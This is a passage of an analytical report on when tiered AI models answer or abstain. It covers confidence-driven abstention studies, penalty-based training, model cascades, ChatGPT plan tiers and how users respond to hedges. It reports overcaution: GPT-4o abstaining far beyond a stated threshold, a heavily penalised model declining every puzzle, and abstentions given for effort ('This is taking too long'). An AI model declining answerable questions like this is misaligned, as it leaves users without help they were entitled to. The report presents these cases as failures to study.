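*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports much larger effects. The experiment used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple-choice questions with four options. Each model first had to choose an answer, and its confidence was estimated from its output probabilities. It then got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its confidence in the first round predicted which ones much better than the difficulty of the question did. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

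This correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They recorded the model's internal activity on 25 questions it was confident about and 25 it wasn't, and took the difference between the two averages. Then they added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them under the strongest push toward low confidence, and on 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from shifting the model's confidence between the answers and the option to abstain.

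In the last part of the study, the prompt told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100. The researchers modelled abstention as a function of T and the confidence C from the first round:

chance of abstaining = σ(b₀ + b₁T − b₂C)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and the b terms are constants fitted to each model. (The full version has a small extra term for difficulty.) A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to abstaining where T equals C. GPT-4o's fitted switching point was

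T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

GPT-4o responded to the stated threshold, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. At 100% confidence, the two were equally likely at a threshold of 82%, so under the fitted model, GPT-4o would abstain more often than not at a threshold of 90%, even when it was certain. Raising the threshold by 10 points raised the accuracy of its answers by only about 1 point.

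### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The consequences of abstaining may matter more. In Mohamadi and colleagues' test, an abstention earned nothing and led to no further step. In the threshold test, choosing the fifth option meant seeking advice from an "oracle" model, which the prompt described as knowing all the correct answers, with no mention of delay. If that fallback is worth as much as a right answer, v = 1 in the earlier formula, and the threshold becomes (λ + 1) / (1 + λ), or 100%, whatever the penalty. GPT-4o's extra caution might therefore have been a sensible response to the fallback on offer.

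The prompts also differed. One stated a threshold, while the other stated a penalty that the model had to convert into a threshold. The causal study mostly limited the model to a single-token answer. Mohamadi and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a model could settle on an answer that initially had low confidence.

The causal study also chose models and prompts that produced abstentions. It excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because that model abstained only 4% of the time. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at most thresholds with GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best at a threshold of 100%. The study is therefore good evidence that confidence affects which questions a model declines, but weaker evidence that a model will decline enough of them when told to.

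*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effects of the prompt's wording and the threshold. The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a threshold and the matching credit for abstaining.

| Change to the prompt | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Limit the reply to an answer or "I abstain", at a threshold of 75% | rises from 20% to 91% |
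| Raise the threshold from 50% to 90%, with that limit | falls by 0.8 points |
| Raise the threshold from 50% to 90%, without that limit | falls by 5.5 points |

Adding the "I abstain" line would sharply increase abstention, but the models would decline about as often at any threshold. A company that saw only the increase could easily conclude that the model was following its threshold.

The models' poor knowledge of their own chances of being right can't be the whole explanation. Moon also told them the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions scored 0.04 on average. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

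More capable models respond better to a stated threshold, but still not well enough. Moon notes that Kalai and colleagues tested four models with thresholds written into the questions, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four still scored worse than a model that declines every question would.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, suggest a mechanism for this kind of failure. They studied ten models on questions that had no answer or lacked the necessary information. Parts of the model that favor answering acted in earlier layers than parts that favor abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the outcome. A small classifier that read the activity of these parts was right about whether to answer 12 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences were. The study didn't vary thresholds,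 but a similar early commitment to answering could explain why a warning in the prompt has so little effect.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that developers have to teach abstention during training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers gives 0 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, which encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do.

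They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. With no penalty, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and nearly all the rest wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right, declined 19.5% and got 3% wrong. Models trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 declined 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, fewer than 1% of the answers were wrong.

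The model trained at λ = 20 ended up declining every puzzle, which earns 0 points. This was a failure of training, because the model trained at λ = 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle with the same penalty of 20. The λ = 10 model had also declined 97% of the easier puzzles for a time during training, but it recovered.

The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle. If every attempt is "I don't know", they all score 0, so the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes a similar trap. A model that starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average can drift toward answering nothing and take an extremely long time to recover. A developer who wants a very cautious tier may therefore have to raise the penalty gradually or start from a model that already declines some questions.

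Mohamadi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. The table gives results per 100 problems. The last two columns show each model's score at two values of λ.

| Penalty in training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 54 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 69 | 25 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 68 | 25 |
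| 5 | 81.8 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 66 | 30 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.75 | 55 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed only 2.5 more errors and lost 19 right answers. The model trained without a penalty correctly answered 75% of the problems that the most cautious model usually declined. Declining those problems was correct under a penalty of 10, which requires a 91% chance of being right, but would be wasteful for homework help.

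The model's knowledge limits what the method can do. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical exam questions with a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% of them and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it declined 99.6% of the questions. None of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy that this penalty requires, so declining nearly every medical question was reasonable, unlike on the puzzles.

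### One model for several penalties

To avoid training a separate model for every penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single MATH model with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall.

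The reward helps explain this. If the model ignores the stated penalty, its expected reward is

P(right) − 3.6 × P(wrong)

which is the same as training at a fixed penalty of 3.6. The model can therefore do fairly well without learning to read the penalty at all.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with the larger Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained it with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in the prompt and a reward matched to each, then tested it at 65% and 85%. The share of questions it answered was 2.0 percentage points lower at 85% than at 65%. The drop was 2.2 points for a control model trained on the same prompts with a fixed penalty, so matching the reward to the threshold didn't make the model more responsive.

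Training on more thresholds may help. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on two thresholds, and the model answered 17% of questions at an untrained threshold of 30% but 31% at the stricter 50%. A version trained on four thresholds, with more examples, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But both versions answered far more questions when told to be brief, an instruction a company might give a fast tier. With "Keep your reply to a few words." added to the prompt, they answered about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%. Without that line, the first version had answered only 1%.

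These results favor giving each tier its own training over writing a different threshold into each tier's prompt. They don't show that the penalties should differ, and a company that wants one rule could train both tiers with the same λ. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty within one model size at a time, so they didn't test this directly.

Separate training also doesn't help a tier that receives both trivial and serious questions. A model trained with one penalty for wrong answers isn't trained to be more careful with a child's dose than with film trivia unless it is less likely to be right about the dose. The company would need several versions of each tier and a way to recognize which questions are serious.

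### Applying the threshold outside the model

A company can instead let the model answer every question and apply the threshold to a separate confidence score, as the cascades described earlier do. One model can then serve any number of thresholds, and a stricter threshold never lets more answers through.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with Reinforced Hesitation. They trained another MATH model to state its confidence accurately and applied the threshold afterward. At λ = 1, it scored only 1.5 points per 100 problems less than the model trained for that penalty. At λ = 10, it scored about 17 points, while the model trained for that penalty scored about 35. Its confidence was useful but not precise enough near a threshold of 91%, so it declined many problems it had solved correctly. For most everyday questions, the flexibility would probably be worth the small loss seen at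 λ = 1.

Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this selector accepted about 41% of answers at a 65% threshold and 21% at an 85% threshold. That 20-point change is ten times the change they got by stating the threshold in the prompt. Of the accepted answers, 16% and 11% were wrong, respectively, which is within what the thresholds allow.

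The same selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. At the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers it let through were wrong, more than twice the 15% allowed. The real error rate was probably lower, because the automatic grading rejected some correct answers. Averaged over both thresholds, the selector scored slightly worse than declining everything. Moon also found that confidence scores corrected on one set of questions could do worse than declining everything on another. Such a filter therefore needs tuning on users' own questions, and checking each answer adds some delay.

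### Passing declined questions to a less cautious model

Mohamadi and colleagues also combined their models into a cascade that starts with the model trained at λ = 10. Whenever a model declines, the question goes to the next one, in the order 5, 2, 1 and 0. On the logic puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. On MATH, it got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries, close to the 91.1% that the unpenalized model reached when the most common of its 16 answers was used.

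The cascade looks less attractive when errors matter. The table shows the MATH results per 100 problems as each model joins.

| Training penalties, in order | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average queries | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 55 | 35 |
| 10, 5 | 82.6 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 1.34 | 67 | 29 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 1.46 | 68 | 24 |
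| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.53 | 68 | 20 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.58 | 60 | −10 |

The last model adds 1.4 right answers and 3.1 wrong ones, so it is worth including only if an error does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good. At λ = 3, no version of the cascade beats the single model trained at a penalty of 1, which scores 69 with one query. All five models are the same size and differ mainly in how readily they answer. A real deliberative tier would usually also have more knowledge or better reasoning, so it could add more right answers for each new error.

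Asking the same model again can also help, because its response can vary between attempts. On the puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues re-asked the model trained at λ = 1 up to 64 times until it gave an answer. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%. On MATH, allowing up to 16 attempts raised right answers from 87.6% to 90.3% and took an average of only 1.43 queries per problem.

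Many of the abstentions on the puzzles had more to do with effort than inability. In 59% of a sample of 44 abstentions, the model gave reasons such as "This is taking too long". The prompt included an instruction to decline if the model couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens. The unpenalized model solved one puzzle every time, while the model trained at λ = 10 declined it in 72% of attempts. A token limit during training may therefore teach a fast tier to give up on problems it could solve, and a second attempt can recover some of them.

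Re-asking also weakens the threshold the model learned. If a model declines a problem in 80% of attempts, the chance that it declines 16 times in a row is only about 3%. The answer it eventually gives may be a lucky solution or just a less cautious guess. A company that plans to re-ask should therefore choose the training penalty by testing the whole procedure, including the longest wait it is willing to impose on a user.

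## Which tier people use for high-stakes questions

People who want the fast tier to answer more freely assume that it mostly gets trivial questions, while those who want it to pass questions on assume that the user has access to a better tier. Whether they are right depends on which tier people have and what they ask it. Someone worried about taking two medicines together will probably type the question into an app they already use, on the company's default setting.

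### What each plan provides

In August 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users GPT-5.6 Luna as their default model, unlimited text chats, and a "Think" button that gives the model more time on harder questions (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). People on Go, a paid plan below Plus, got the same. A month earlier, ChatGPT switched people who used up their GPT-5.5 Instant allowance to GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which didn't appear in the model menu.

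Free users get a Luna model by default, though OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which one. In its October 7 release notes, OpenAI announced that Free and Go would use GPT-6 Luna, but a help page that it has updated since then still lists GPT-5.6 Luna. The release notes are more likely to be right, because the help page describes GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming the default", which sounds like text left over from August. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Luna as the fastest and cheapest model in its family.

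The table shows the options for ordinary text chats in late 2026. OpenAI is replacing GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 on all paid settings except Pro.

| Plan | Model for quick answers | Longer thinking | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna | Think, also on Luna | The user presses a button |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | Medium and High | The user moves a slider |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol | Medium to Extra High, or Pro on GPT-6 Astra | The user moves a slider |
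| Business | GPT-6 Sol | Medium to Extra High, or Pro on GPT-6 Astra | The user, or ChatGPT if a setting allows it |

Free users therefore have a slower mode but no larger model. Think may help Luna work out a dose from a child's weight, but it can't supply a fact Luna never learned unless Luna searches for it. This often makes the fallback value, v, lower for a free user than for a subscriber who can switch to a larger model, so the threshold for answering should be lower too.

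Some people have even less choice. Logged-out users can't use Sol. Since July, people in the European Economic Area have again been able to message ChatGPT on WhatsApp without an account. Free users' voice conversations use a "mini" version of OpenAI's voice model.

Google gives people without a Gemini subscription only Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude app has separate controls for the model and its effort, so its users have to know when a question needs more computation. An AI summary above a page of search results gives people even less control, because someone who typed a search query may not have meant to ask an AI anything.

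### How often people choose longer thinking

The best public figures on how many people use longer thinking are from August 2025, just after OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan, and from 7% to 24% on Plus. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the figures on his blog and remarked on how few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o to a reasoning model (Willison, 2025).

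These are shares of users, so the shares of questions were probably lower. If every Plus user sent ten questions a day, and the 24% who used a reasoning model used it for two of them, only about 5% of questions would go to a reasoning model. The figures also cover the first days of a heavily publicized launch, when people may have been trying things out.

The router chose longer thinking for many people, so the rise doesn't show how many wanted it. OpenAI ended automatic switching for Free and Go users in December 2025. On September 14, 2026, it did the same for Plus and Pro, and told users to pick a setting themselves if they wanted longer thinking.

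ChatGPT still escalates automatically in a few cases. Business accounts have a setting called "Higher intelligence", which controls whether ChatGPT can add thinking while Instant is selected. On Plus and Pro, ChatGPT can still switch models for safety. ChatGPT Voice has been able to pass searches and harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the plan, since September 9, five days before OpenAI removed a form of escalation for typed questions.

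Without a router, a question gets longer thinking only if the person asking recognizes the need for it. Many people will recognize it for a tax calculation or a long contract, but this is harder when the danger is something they don't know about. Someone who has never heard that a common painkiller can interact with a blood thinner will see a simple yes-or-no question and have no particular reason to press Think.

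The labels don't help people much in choosing a tier for high-stakes questions. A picture of the free app, published by OpenAI in August, shows that pressing Think opens a box headed "Get smarter answers", which offers an upgrade to Plus or deeper reasoning. OpenAI recommends the slider on paid plans for planning, research, writing, coding and "decisions that need more thought". A person could reasonably read both as advice about difficult work, not about short questions with serious consequences.

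OpenAI has also made its paid settings sound more alike, so that moving from Instant to higher effort feels like the same model taking more time rather than a switch to a model with a different style. This makes ChatGPT more pleasant to use, but a subscriber who forgot that the slider was on Instant is less likely to notice from the tone of the answer.

### What people ask

In October 2026, OpenAI published statistics on 27 months of ChatGPT use. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) went through all 24 files. A language model had sorted a million requests a month from adult users into 23 detailed labels, which OpenAI grouped into seven topics.

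| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Sent by people aged 65 or older | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions, has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. OpenAI's usage study of September 2025, written with economists from Harvard and Duke, found that over 70% of consumer requests were already unrelated to work by June of that year. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time of the study and a billion by August 2026.

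The fall in programming requests matters for a threshold policy because programmers can often check an answer by running the code, while someone asking whether a rash needs a doctor has no such test. The share of older users is still small, but its growth also matters because older people tend to take more medicines.

The topics describe the kind of help people want, not how much harm an error could do. Questions about stretching before a run and chest pain during one could both count as health and fitness. The sample also leaves out business accounts, deleted accounts and everyone who opted out of having their data used for training. People who ask about a private illness may be more likely to opt out, in which case the data would understate how often people ask ChatGPT such questions.

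OpenAI has published more specific counts for health. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about it, according to The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*. That article reports that 40 million Americans ask medical questions each day, while Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* gives the figure as 40 million people. The difference is large, since 40 million Americans would be more than a tenth of the country. The calculations below use the more cautious reading, 40 million people worldwide.

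People send between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including comparing plans, handling claims and understanding bills. That is less than 1% of all health messages if 40 million people each send at least one a day, which adds up to at least 280 million a week.

OpenAI also counted messages from American "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general or children's hospital. Over four weeks in late 2025, people there sent more than 580,000 health messages a week. For some of them, "ask a doctor" means a long drive or a wait until Monday. An abstention leaves them worse off than someone who lives near medical care, so v is lower and the fast tier should answer at somewhat lower confidence. But wrong answers are no less harmful to them, and distance makes it harder to get help after acting on one.

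There are no equally specific counts for legal questions, or for financial questions outside health insurance. A question about an eviction notice could fall under several of OpenAI's topics, depending on whether the tenant wants an explanation, advice or a letter to the landlord.

OpenAI has meanwhile deliberately brought serious questions to its free plan. In July 2026, it began letting adults in the United States connect their medical records to ChatGPT on every individual plan, including Free. They can view lab results and medications, and ask for help understanding a test result or preparing for an appointment. OpenAI says the feature is meant to support medical care, not to provide diagnosis or treatment. In October, it extended a similar feature for bank and investment accounts to Free and Go users in the United States, after offering it first to Pro and then to Plus. OpenAI may use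 a stronger model for these features, but it didn't mention one in its announcements.

The connected records could make a fast tier safer in one respect. If the safety of two medicines depends on the person's kidney function, a model with access to recent lab results may be able to check it. But an answer that cites someone's own blood test will probably seem more trustworthy than a general one, even if the model has misread the result. More than 70% of people using the health feature had chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time, and OpenAI made that the default for new connections in September.

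### Errors in the default models

Sending a high-stakes question to a fast tier is a problem only if the fast tier handles it worse. In one published comparison, OpenAI tested models on financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail, and counted responses with at least one factual error. GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer such responses than GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer.

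OpenAI didn't publish the error rates, but the two reductions are enough to compare the models. For every 100 faulty responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna would give about 38 and Sol about 32, so Luna gives faulty responses roughly a fifth more often than Sol. The change of model generation mattered much more than the difference between the free and paid models. Moving a free account from GPT-5.5 Instant to Luna avoided about 62 of the 100 faulty responses, and upgrading to Sol would have avoided about 6 more.

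An invented error rate shows what this means for passing questions on. Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant made an error in 30% of its responses. Luna's rate would then be 11.4% and Sol's 9.6%. If Sol turns those extra errors into right answers, sending an average question from Luna to Sol is worth

0.018 × (1 + λ)

which is 0.07 points when λ = 3 and 0.18 points when λ = 9. With the earlier penalty of 0.10 for waiting, it would not be worth passing on every ordinary question, but it would be worth passing on every serious one. A fast tier that could identify its doubtful answers would gain more, because the average includes many questions that both models get right.

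OpenAI ran the comparison internally and didn't specify how long each model thought. The comparison counts a response with a wrong date the same as one with a dangerous dose. It also doesn't show how often the models declined or hedged, so a model could have improved partly by answering less. Still, the result weakens the idea that free users get answers of a completely different quality. The larger danger may be that both tiers make some of the same errors and users of either can't spot them.

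OpenAI's August announcement also shows what the company aims for when it tunes its everyday models. In its example, someone in San Francisco asks whether they can cycle to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant begins with "Probably yes", then mentions wind, mist and an official warning about surf and rip currents. GPT-5.6 Sol begins with "Yes", mentions the wind, and leaves out the rip currents. OpenAI calls the second answer stronger because it addresses the real question first and keeps only what the rider needs.

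That is a fair judgement for the cyclist, who asked about rain when the forecast showed almost none. But someone planning to swim after the ride would have wanted the warning, and we can't tell from the question whether the cyclist was. If a company trains a model mainly on examples like this one, the model may learn to treat warnings nobody asked for as clutter, and then omit one when answering a question about medicines. OpenAI's factual tests might not detect this, since an answer can omit a warning without containing an error.

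### An estimate

No public dataset seems to record both the tier that answered a question and what was at stake. The charts in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) come close, because they show how often messages on each plan are about work. They don't show health or legal questions by plan, and a subscriber's message could have gone to either Instant or a thinking setting. The share of serious questions that fast tiers answer therefore has to be estimated.

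Let s be the share of serious questions that come from people on Plus or a higher plan. Let f be the share of serious questions for which Free and Go users press Think, and g the share for which the other subscribers choose longer thinking. The share that gets a quick answer is then

1 − [(1 − s) × f + s × g]

Altman's figures from before the router, at most 1% for free users and 7% for Plus, are a starting point for f and g, since people again have to choose longer thinking themselves. People may well be more likely to choose it when a question is serious, so the table multiplies both figures by 1, 3 and 10. OpenAI's count of a billion weekly users doesn't separate free users from subscribers, so s is a guess. The table uses 20% and 40% for s, to allow for subscribers being a minority who ask more questions each.

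| Use of longer thinking for serious questions, compared with the old rates | Quick answers if s = 20% | Quick answers if s = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 98% | 97% |
| 3 times as high | 93% | 90% |
| 10 times as high | 78% | 66% |

The bottom row already assumes high rates, with subscribers choosing longer thinking for 70% of their serious questions and free users for 10%. The result also holds if we instead triple the rates Altman reported with the router running. Free users would then use Think for 21% of serious questions, and subscribers would use longer thinking for 72%. Fast modes would still answer 69% of serious questions if s is 20%, and 59% if it is 40%.

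Under some assumptions, most serious questions get longer thinking. If s is 40% and subscribers use longer thinking for every serious question, free users would have to press Think only one time in six. That seems unlikely given how few people used the old menu, but the old menu is an imperfect guide because reasoning models in early 2025 were slower to reach and had tighter limits. A button beside the message box, with no fixed limit on text chats, could be much more popular. A subscriber might also leave the slider on High and get longer thinking for every question.

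Counting Think as slow also favors the deliberative tier. Think runs on the same small model, so it may belong with the fast tier for questions that depend on stored facts. Moving it there raises the share in the most generous cell of the table from 66% to 72%.

Most serious questions on ChatGPT's individual plans probably go to a fast tier, and the estimate supports this fairly strongly. The evidence is weaker for AI as a whole. Gemini's free plan suggests the same pattern, but there are no comparable figures on how often its users choose longer thinking. Professionals also ask some of the most consequential questions, such as a hospital doctor's question about a dose, which can affect a patient who never sees the answer. These questions often go through business accounts or specialized products such as ChatGPT for Clinicians, which the published usage data leave out.

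Fast tiers can receive most serious questions even when those questions are a tiny part of their traffic. Suppose one health question in twenty is serious. If 40 million people each ask one health question a day, 2 million of those questions are serious, and at the middle row's 93%, fast tiers answer nearly 1.9 million of them. But health accounts for about 5% of messages, so serious health questions would be only about 0.25% of all messages.

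Such a small share still affects the best single threshold. If those questions have λ = 99 and all the others have λ = 0.25, as in the earlier example, the average penalty is about 0.50 and the threshold is 33%, compared with 20% for trivial questions alone. People with trivial questions then lose usable answers, while people with serious ones get answers with confidence far below the 99% they need. The company might not notice this in its overall satisfaction figures, because 399 of every 400 questions were not serious.

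That counts against letting a fast tier answer more freely, unless it can recognize serious questions. It doesn't show that a fast tier should be more cautious than a slow one about the same question, and free users often have no better model to turn to. The figures do give a company reason to send high-stakes questions to a stronger model or a search tool without waiting for the user to ask, at least where one is available.

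OpenAI could replace most of this estimate with a count. It already has a language model sort a million messages a month, and its systems record which model answered each one and how long it thought. If OpenAI added a label for how much harm a wrong answer could do, it could publish the share of high-stakes questions at each thinking level without revealing anyone's conversations.

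## How users respond to hedges, abstentions and delays

If fast tiers answer most serious questions, their hedges protect only the people who read them and then act differently. Researchers have run controlled experiments on hedging, waiting and visible reasoning. There is much less evidence on whether people know which tier answered them or would switch to a slower one.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

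In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. People in these groups could also follow links or search the web. In two of the three, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

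| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |

First-person hedges made people less likely to accept wrong answers without making them less likely to accept right ones. The overall gain was statistically significant for first-person hedges but not for impersonal ones, and the separate analysis of right and wrong answers was exploratory. People who saw first-person hedges still accepted just over half of the wrong answers.

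Within the first-person group, individual hedges did have a downside. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.9% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. If the AI's answer has probability p of being right, the hedge therefore helps on balance when

8.4 × (1 − p) > 3.7 × p

or when p is below about 69%. The error penalty λ drops out because everyone had to answer yes or no, so each change of mind turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The same calculation gives about 57% for impersonal hedges. These are rough figures, but they suggest that hedging answers that are very likely to be right can do more harm than good on any tier. Someone who can respond to a hedge by not taking the pills is in a different position, and high stakes then justify hedging at higher confidence.

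Hedges probably helped partly because people could look for information elsewhere. When answers had a first-person hedge, 34% of people reported doing their own internet search, compared with 23% when answers didn't have one.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants estimated how likely each of 40 AI answers was to be right, using only their own knowledge and the AI's explanation. With ordinary explanations, the AUROC of their estimates was about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. When the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", participants' confidence rose with the certainty expressed.

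Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at judging whether the AI's answers were right, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, it was right 33% of the time, while the AI answer they rejected was right 39% of the time. They could tell from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they had no way to find a better one. A fast tier's hedges will probably help users more if they come with a source to check or a slower tier to try.

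### Wording, numbers and length

Small changes in the wording of a hedge can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on none of the answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, but the largest differences are too big to be noise. If a company tunes the tone of each tier separately, people may rely on two tiers very differently even when both hedge at the same confidence.

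The evidence for showing users an uncertainty score is disappointing, although a percentage should in theory let them apply their own thresholds. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three displays on 192 people who answered eight medical questions with AI help. A bar showing one uncertainty score for the whole response had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI or how often they were right. Highlighting individual doubtful words raised agreement from 67% to 73%. Showing a score for each reasoning step made people search the web less and reduced link-clicking from 56% to 32% of questions.

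None of the displays improved accuracy. The model generated the scores itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models often remain overconfident when wrong. More accurate scores might work better, but a company shouldn't assume that adding "70%" to an answer will make people more careful.

Longer explanations can also make people too confident. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A".

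A confident tone has a similar effect. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement and reasoning about a scenario with an image. Confident wording lowered the odds that people would report an error in the reasoning by about 39%, enough to reduce a detection rate of 50% to 38%. It didn't change their stated trust in the system. People reported an error in 69% of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself but in only 39% when it left out an important step. Moral judgements differ from factual questions, but a missing warning about a medicine could be just as hard to notice. A deliberative tier that writes long, assured answers may therefore need hedges even though it makes fewer errors.

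### How often a tier hedges

If a fast tier and a deliberative tier follow the same rule for when to hedge, the fast tier will hedge more often. Its users might learn to ignore the hedges, while users of the deliberative tier might start to trust every answer without one. No experiment seems to have tested either effect over weeks of ordinary use.

In a single-session study by Kim and colleagues, participants still responded to hedges when half of the eight answers had one. However, their desire to use the system was lower with first-person hedges (2.91 on a five-point scale) than without hedges (3.25). A fast tier that hedges half of its answers could lose users before they get used to the hedges.

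They also found no sign that hedging some answers makes people trust the others more. People agreed with 56% of the unhedged wrong answers in the first-person group, 67% in the impersonal group and 67% in the group that saw no hedges. But the hedges were random, so a missing hedge carried no information.

A deliberative tier with accurate hedges would give people better reason to trust its plain answers. In the earlier example with 100 questions per tier, 7.5% of the deliberative tier's answers were wrong when it answered only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right. Someone who gets twelve such answers has about a 39% chance of seeing no errors, and could then easily stop checking. Rare hedges can therefore lead people to trust a tier too much, even when the hedges are accurate.

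### Waiting and visible reasoning

The third position relies partly on people treating a quick answer as provisional. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each response began. People rated the responses as slightly more thoughtful after the longer waits (about 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.8 after 2 seconds), and as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2.

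Participants' trust in the information didn't differ significantly with response speed, so speed alone doesn't seem to work as a warning. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 14% suspected technical problems.

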